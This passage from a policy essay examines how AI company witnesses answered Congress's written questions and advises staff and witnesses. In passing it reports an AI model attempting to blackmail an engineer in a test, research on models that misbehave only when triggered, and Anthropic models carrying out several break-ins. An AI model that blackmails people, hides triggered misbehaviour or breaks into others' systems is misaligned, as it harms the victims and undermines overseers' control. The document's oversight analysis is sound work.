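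Estimates like this depend heavily on who picks the tests. When CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro that April, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on those CAISI had committed to in advance. Clark named a few of the benchmarks on which R1 had lagged, but didn't explain how Anthropic converted scores into months.

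His figure of six months is therefore best read as one company's estimate for the middle of 2025. It doesn't describe DeepSeek in 2026, and DeepSeek is no longer always the right Chinese company to measure. CAISI assessed that the most capable open-weight model in June 2026 was probably GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as an American model from December 2025.

### Loss of control, and whether Clark held back

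Neither Moulton nor Stevens asked Clark about loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system. Several members had raised it at the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of a rogue AI army. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on models that behave normally until something triggers them to misbehave. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii brought up superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but left no time for an answer, which could easily have been requested in writing.

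In *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025), a newsletter post written the week after the hearing, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Clark said many helpful things but repeatedly "pulled back from the brink". When Dunn asked about the blackmail test, for instance, Clark reassured him that Anthropic studies and publishes such problems. When members asked about jobs, Clark didn't mention Amodei's prediction that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. When a member asked whether the law should require some minimum outside verification of AI models, Clark said it was too early, because companies and the government first had to agree on the tests. Mowshowitz thought the answer should have been yes.

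Mowshowitz went further and accused Anthropic of hiding how bad the situation was. That seems too strong, because the examples in the post are of things that Anthropic or Amodei had already made public. The complaint is about emphasis. Clark had also brought up the blackmail test himself in his opening statement, where he said that someone could build "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. He later told Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that nobody would want an AI capable of blackmail to design its successor. The hearing was about competition with China, and one member questioned Anthropic's links to the Biden administration, so a witness who sounded more alarmed might have persuaded fewer people. Mowshowitz acknowledged this dilemma but didn't think Clark's caution was a good strategy.

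The criticism is harder to answer on mandatory testing. Wanting good tests before requiring them is reasonable, and Clark did say that standard tests for national security risks should ideally exist within a year. But in 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that the science of testing was in its infancy, and he still recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. He added that this might slow AI development substantially, and that the slowdown might be necessary. Clark's position in 2025 was weaker, and no member asked him in writing why it had changed.

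## Advice for staff who ask and witnesses who answer

Congressional staff can write questions so that a bad answer is obvious, even though they can't force a company to answer well. Witnesses can make a good answer much easier to find and check.

### Writing the question

The wording of Edward Markey's 2025 questions about hallucinations made it easy for Altman to avoid the subject. Markey first asked about guardrails against misuse, so "this issue" in the next question could mean misuse or hallucination. Altman's reply about usage policies was passable only if the issue was misuse. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, received the same two questions, took the issue to be hallucination and gave figures. If Markey had asked how often GPT-4.1 makes up facts and how OpenAI measures it, a reply about usage policies would clearly not have answered him.

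It's best to ask for something that is plainly either in the reply or missing from it, such as a number, a threshold, a date or a document. Staff who don't know what figures a company might hold can get help from outside testers. In 2025 Senator Chris Coons asked Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media what data would help in evaluating AI products. The list that Torney sent back could go to a company almost unchanged:

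- how often safety filters miss harmful material, and how often they block harmless material, by type of harm and age group
- how accurately the company estimates users' ages
- how often users heed a warning and how often they get around it
- what results the company considers acceptable when it tests its products for young people.

Each question should cover one matter, and staff should ask for a separate answer to each. Senator Jacky Rosen asked Smith how Congress could protect Americans from AI models made in adversary nations, and then whether anyone could use such models safely. Smith answered the first question only with "See the answer below". The answer below is about tests and filters that customers can apply, and doesn't mention Congress. This omission would have been easy to miss if Rosen had combined the two questions.

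Staff should also check the transcript for promises and quote them in written questions. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told Senator John Kennedy that OpenAI could give the senator's office a long list of dangerous-capability evaluations, and agreed to send it. Kennedy's written question asked for a list without mentioning the promise, and Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card. Quoting the promise would have made it more awkward for Altman to send anything else.

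Another useful question is what the company doesn't know. Greg Casar and colleagues asked Anthropic this in their August 2026 letter about its models' three break-ins, though by Casar's account they didn't get a full answer. Companies sometimes admit ignorance. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked Smith what standards the government should develop, he wrote that there was "a dearth of consensus reference points" on which AI risks are most likely and how to test for them reliably. He suggested that NIST work out how to tell whether a test is scientifically valid. An obvious follow-up is to ask Microsoft which of its own tests it trusts least.

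### Asking several witnesses the same thing

Several senators sent Altman and Smith the same or similar questions in 2025. The answers, published in the volume from the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, are more informative when read side by side.

| Subject | Altman, OpenAI | Smith, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Steps against hallucinations | Usage policies | One product's pass rate rose from 88.6% to 95.7% |
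| Support for expanding coal power for AI data centres | A matter for policymakers and the energy sector | No business case for it |
| Backup diesel generators | Not currently using any | Has generators, mostly diesel, at all its data centre sites |
| Energy used in training | No figure and no reason | No figure, because AI shares its sites with other services |

Just before his reply about diesel, Altman wrote that partners such as Oracle and Microsoft had been responsible for planning data centres so far. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, wrote that the data centres it uses have diesel generators that its providers own. OpenAI's models therefore probably did run in buildings with diesel backup, and Altman's reply was true only of generators that OpenAI itself operated. Staff could avoid this problem by asking about every site where a company trains or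 runs its models, whoever owns it.

The wording of a question also needs to match across witnesses. Markey asked Altman about the energy used to train GPT-4.1 "and any new AI models", but asked Smith about new models trained in the past year. Even if both had given a figure, the two figures would have been hard to compare.

An independent expert can expose a different kind of gap in a witness's answer. In 2023 Dick Durbin asked Altman whether there was a way to deploy AI without worsening children's mental health. Altman didn't answer yes or no. He wrote that OpenAI didn't sell ads or try to maximize the time people spent on its products, that it barred children under 13, and that it trained its models to refuse to produce self-harm and sexual content.

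Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who testified beside Altman, appears to have received the same question. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) wrote, "I don't immediately see a way to guarantee their safety". He described a chatbot that had coached a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl in deceiving her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. He thought age limits were worth considering. Marcus couldn't have supplied the facts about OpenAI's controls, but he answered Durbin's question much more directly than Altman did. Independent experts also reuse material, though. Marcus gave Durbin and Kennedy largely the same list of proposed regulations, much as Altman had reused the answer on licensing.

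Outsiders can also raise problems that companies have little reason to mention. Coons asked Torney what might deter independent research, and Torney replied that Common Sense Media's risk assessments technically violate the terms of service of nearly every major platform it evaluates. OpenAI's policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing". Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, prohibited users from misrepresenting their affiliation, but testers have to pose as teenagers to check the protections for teenagers. Torney acknowledged that companies might not enforce such terms against child-safety nonprofits, and cited no case in which a company had enforced them. The terms plausibly deter research, but Torney's answers don't show how much. A senator could ask each company whether it will promise in writing not to sue or suspend researchers who test its products in good faith.

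Former employees and directors are worth asking too. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* lists Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff, among the witnesses at the subcommittee's September 2024 hearing. A question about how OpenAI's safety board made decisions should go to people like them as well as to Altman. Committees already send written questions to a wide range of witnesses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence*, the published record of a 2023 hearing, includes answers from the heads of two research organisations, an investor and the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

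### Pressing an incomplete reply

Casar's second letter to Anthropic, from September 2026, is a good model for a follow-up because it lists exactly what was missing. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. According to Casar, the company had not fully explained which models, period and types of test these covered, or whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The last question was worth repeating, because by 9 September, a week after the letter, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

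OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, so Casar also asked whether Anthropic would publish one of comparable depth, and by what date. When Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented" the models' behaviour, Casar asked for the evidence and replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

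Staff can follow up on a QFR in the same way, usually on a single page. They should quote the question and the reply, say what is missing and set a deadline. It would also help to ask for less than Casar and colleagues did. Their long original letter combined requests for facts with requests for promises, such as a guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. A company can answer only the easier requests in a list like that and still appear cooperative.

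### Writing the answer

A witness should answer first, then add context. When Brian Schatz asked whether Smith supported President Trump's efforts to expand coal power for AI data centres, Smith took six sentences to get to his answer, that Microsoft saw no business case for it. A busy reader might well have stopped before then and concluded that Smith was avoiding the question.

Figures need enough detail for a reader to judge them. Smith's answer on hallucinations was far better than Altman's, but it's hard to tell how much it proves. Microsoft changed the standing instructions given to the model in Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots, which raised the pass rate on relevant questions from 88.6% to 95.7% and cut failures by about 62%. Smith did not name the model, give the number of questions or say who judged the answers. An improvement of this size could easily be chance with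 50 questions in each round, but almost certainly not with 1,000. The example also came from a 2023 release, but Markey was worried about reports that newer models were hallucinating more.

If a witness can't give a figure, the reply should explain why. When asked about training energy, Smith wrote that Microsoft could not yet separate AI's energy use from that of its other services and was working on further analysis. Markey could have asked when that analysis would be ready. Altman's answer on energy included nothing similar to follow up on.

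It also helps for witnesses to admit the limits of their knowledge, because this makes their other answers easier to trust. Smith told Rosen that Microsoft was not involved in efforts to manage radio spectrum with AI, and Marcus told Kennedy that the exact structure of regulatory agencies was outside his expertise.

Witnesses should attach the document they rely on and cite the page, as Altman did in 2023. If they only refer to a document, they should write out its title and date, because links can disappear in print. Smith referred Schatz to "a blog post" from the start of the year, and the printed volume gives neither its title nor its web address.

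### A worked example

Suppose a senator is worried that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. An early draft of the question might read, "What steps are you taking to ensure that your models are safe?" A company could truthfully reply that it tests its models extensively and takes safety seriously, and the senator would learn nothing about that risk.

The version below divides the subject into five requests. **The company, the model and every date and figure in the answers are invented.** In the imagined test, people without biology training plan a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half can use the model and the internet, and the others only the internet.

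| Rewritten question | Draft answer (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. When did you last test, before releasing Model X 2.1, whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon? | We finished the last test on 12 January and released the model on 3 February. |
| 2. What result would have made you delay the release? | A gain of 20 percentage points or more over people who had only the internet. We set this threshold on 4 November, before testing began. |
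| 3. What was the result? Please include the number of participants and who judged their work. | The gain was 12.5 points. With the model, 14 of 40 people wrote a workable plan, compared with 9 of 40 without it. Three outside biologists judged the plans without knowing who had used the model. |
| 4. What does this result leave uncertain? | The trial was small. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 32, so we can't rule out a gain above our threshold. The harmless task may also differ from a real one in ways we don't understand. |
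| 5. Please send the full test report, and say what you have removed from it and why. | We attach the report. We removed the task instructions and the list of steps where the model helped most, because they could guide an attacker. CAISI has the complete version. |

A general assurance would now leave obvious gaps, especially in the answers to questions 2 and 3. The draft answer doesn't make the company look especially good, because the company released the model even though its own trial could not rule out a gain above the threshold. A senator could ask why without knowing any biology.

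The company might have a reasonable reply. If the success rates stayed the same, it would need about 275 people in each group to exclude a gain of 20 points, nearly seven times as many as it tested. It might have decided that extra safeguards were a better use of the time. But if it said so, Congress could judge that decision for itself.

### Objections

A company's lawyers will often prefer a vague answer, and on narrow legal grounds they may be right. The false-statements law punishes only knowing and willful falsehoods, but an honest figure is still much more likely than a statement of principle to turn out wrong and cause trouble. The best protection is to say exactly what the figure covers. The invented company above claims only that 14 of 40 people succeeded in one test in January, which is much easier to defend than a claim that its model is safe. Vague assurances also carry risks.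 After any serious accident, a plaintiff could quote Altman's 2025 statement that OpenAI "will always be committed to" developing AI safely.

Trade secrets can justify withholding a figure, but rarely a refusal to explain why it is being withheld. A company that doesn't want rivals to learn how much energy it used to train one model could give a range, or a total for all its models over a year. It could also offer a private briefing, as Amodei did on biology in 2023, although the public can't check what is said in one.

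The risk of helping attackers is a stronger objection. Casar wanted Anthropic to release logs of real break-ins, which might reveal the models' techniques and weaknesses in the victims' systems. But an outside reviewer can read sensitive material and publish conclusions. Anthropic had said it would work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review, and Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full. For test results, a company can follow CAISI's example and explain how it scored the answers without publishing the questions.

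Most written answers probably have few readers, but one can be enough if that reader is drafting a bill or, like Casar's office, checking each reply against the question. Witnesses can make their answers easier to find by publishing a copy, especially when the committee doesn't print them.

RAND, a research organisation whose staff often testify, publishes written answers on its own website as addenda to the original testimony. *The Challenges and the Benefits for U.S. National Security* (Miller, 2018) contains answers about aid to Afghanistan that were submitted on 28 June 2018. RAND published them the next day, with a suggested citation. *Reforming the American Military Officer Personnel System* (Rostker, 2016) includes the committee's questions with the answers, which saves readers from having to look for them elsewhere. In the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's 2023 volume, the questions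 to Marcus begin on page 90 and the answers on page 166, with the GPT-4 system card in between. RAND was still publishing addenda in July 2025, when it posted one two days after its author submitted it to a Senate committee. AI companies already publish system cards on their websites, and could easily post their answers to Congress beside them.
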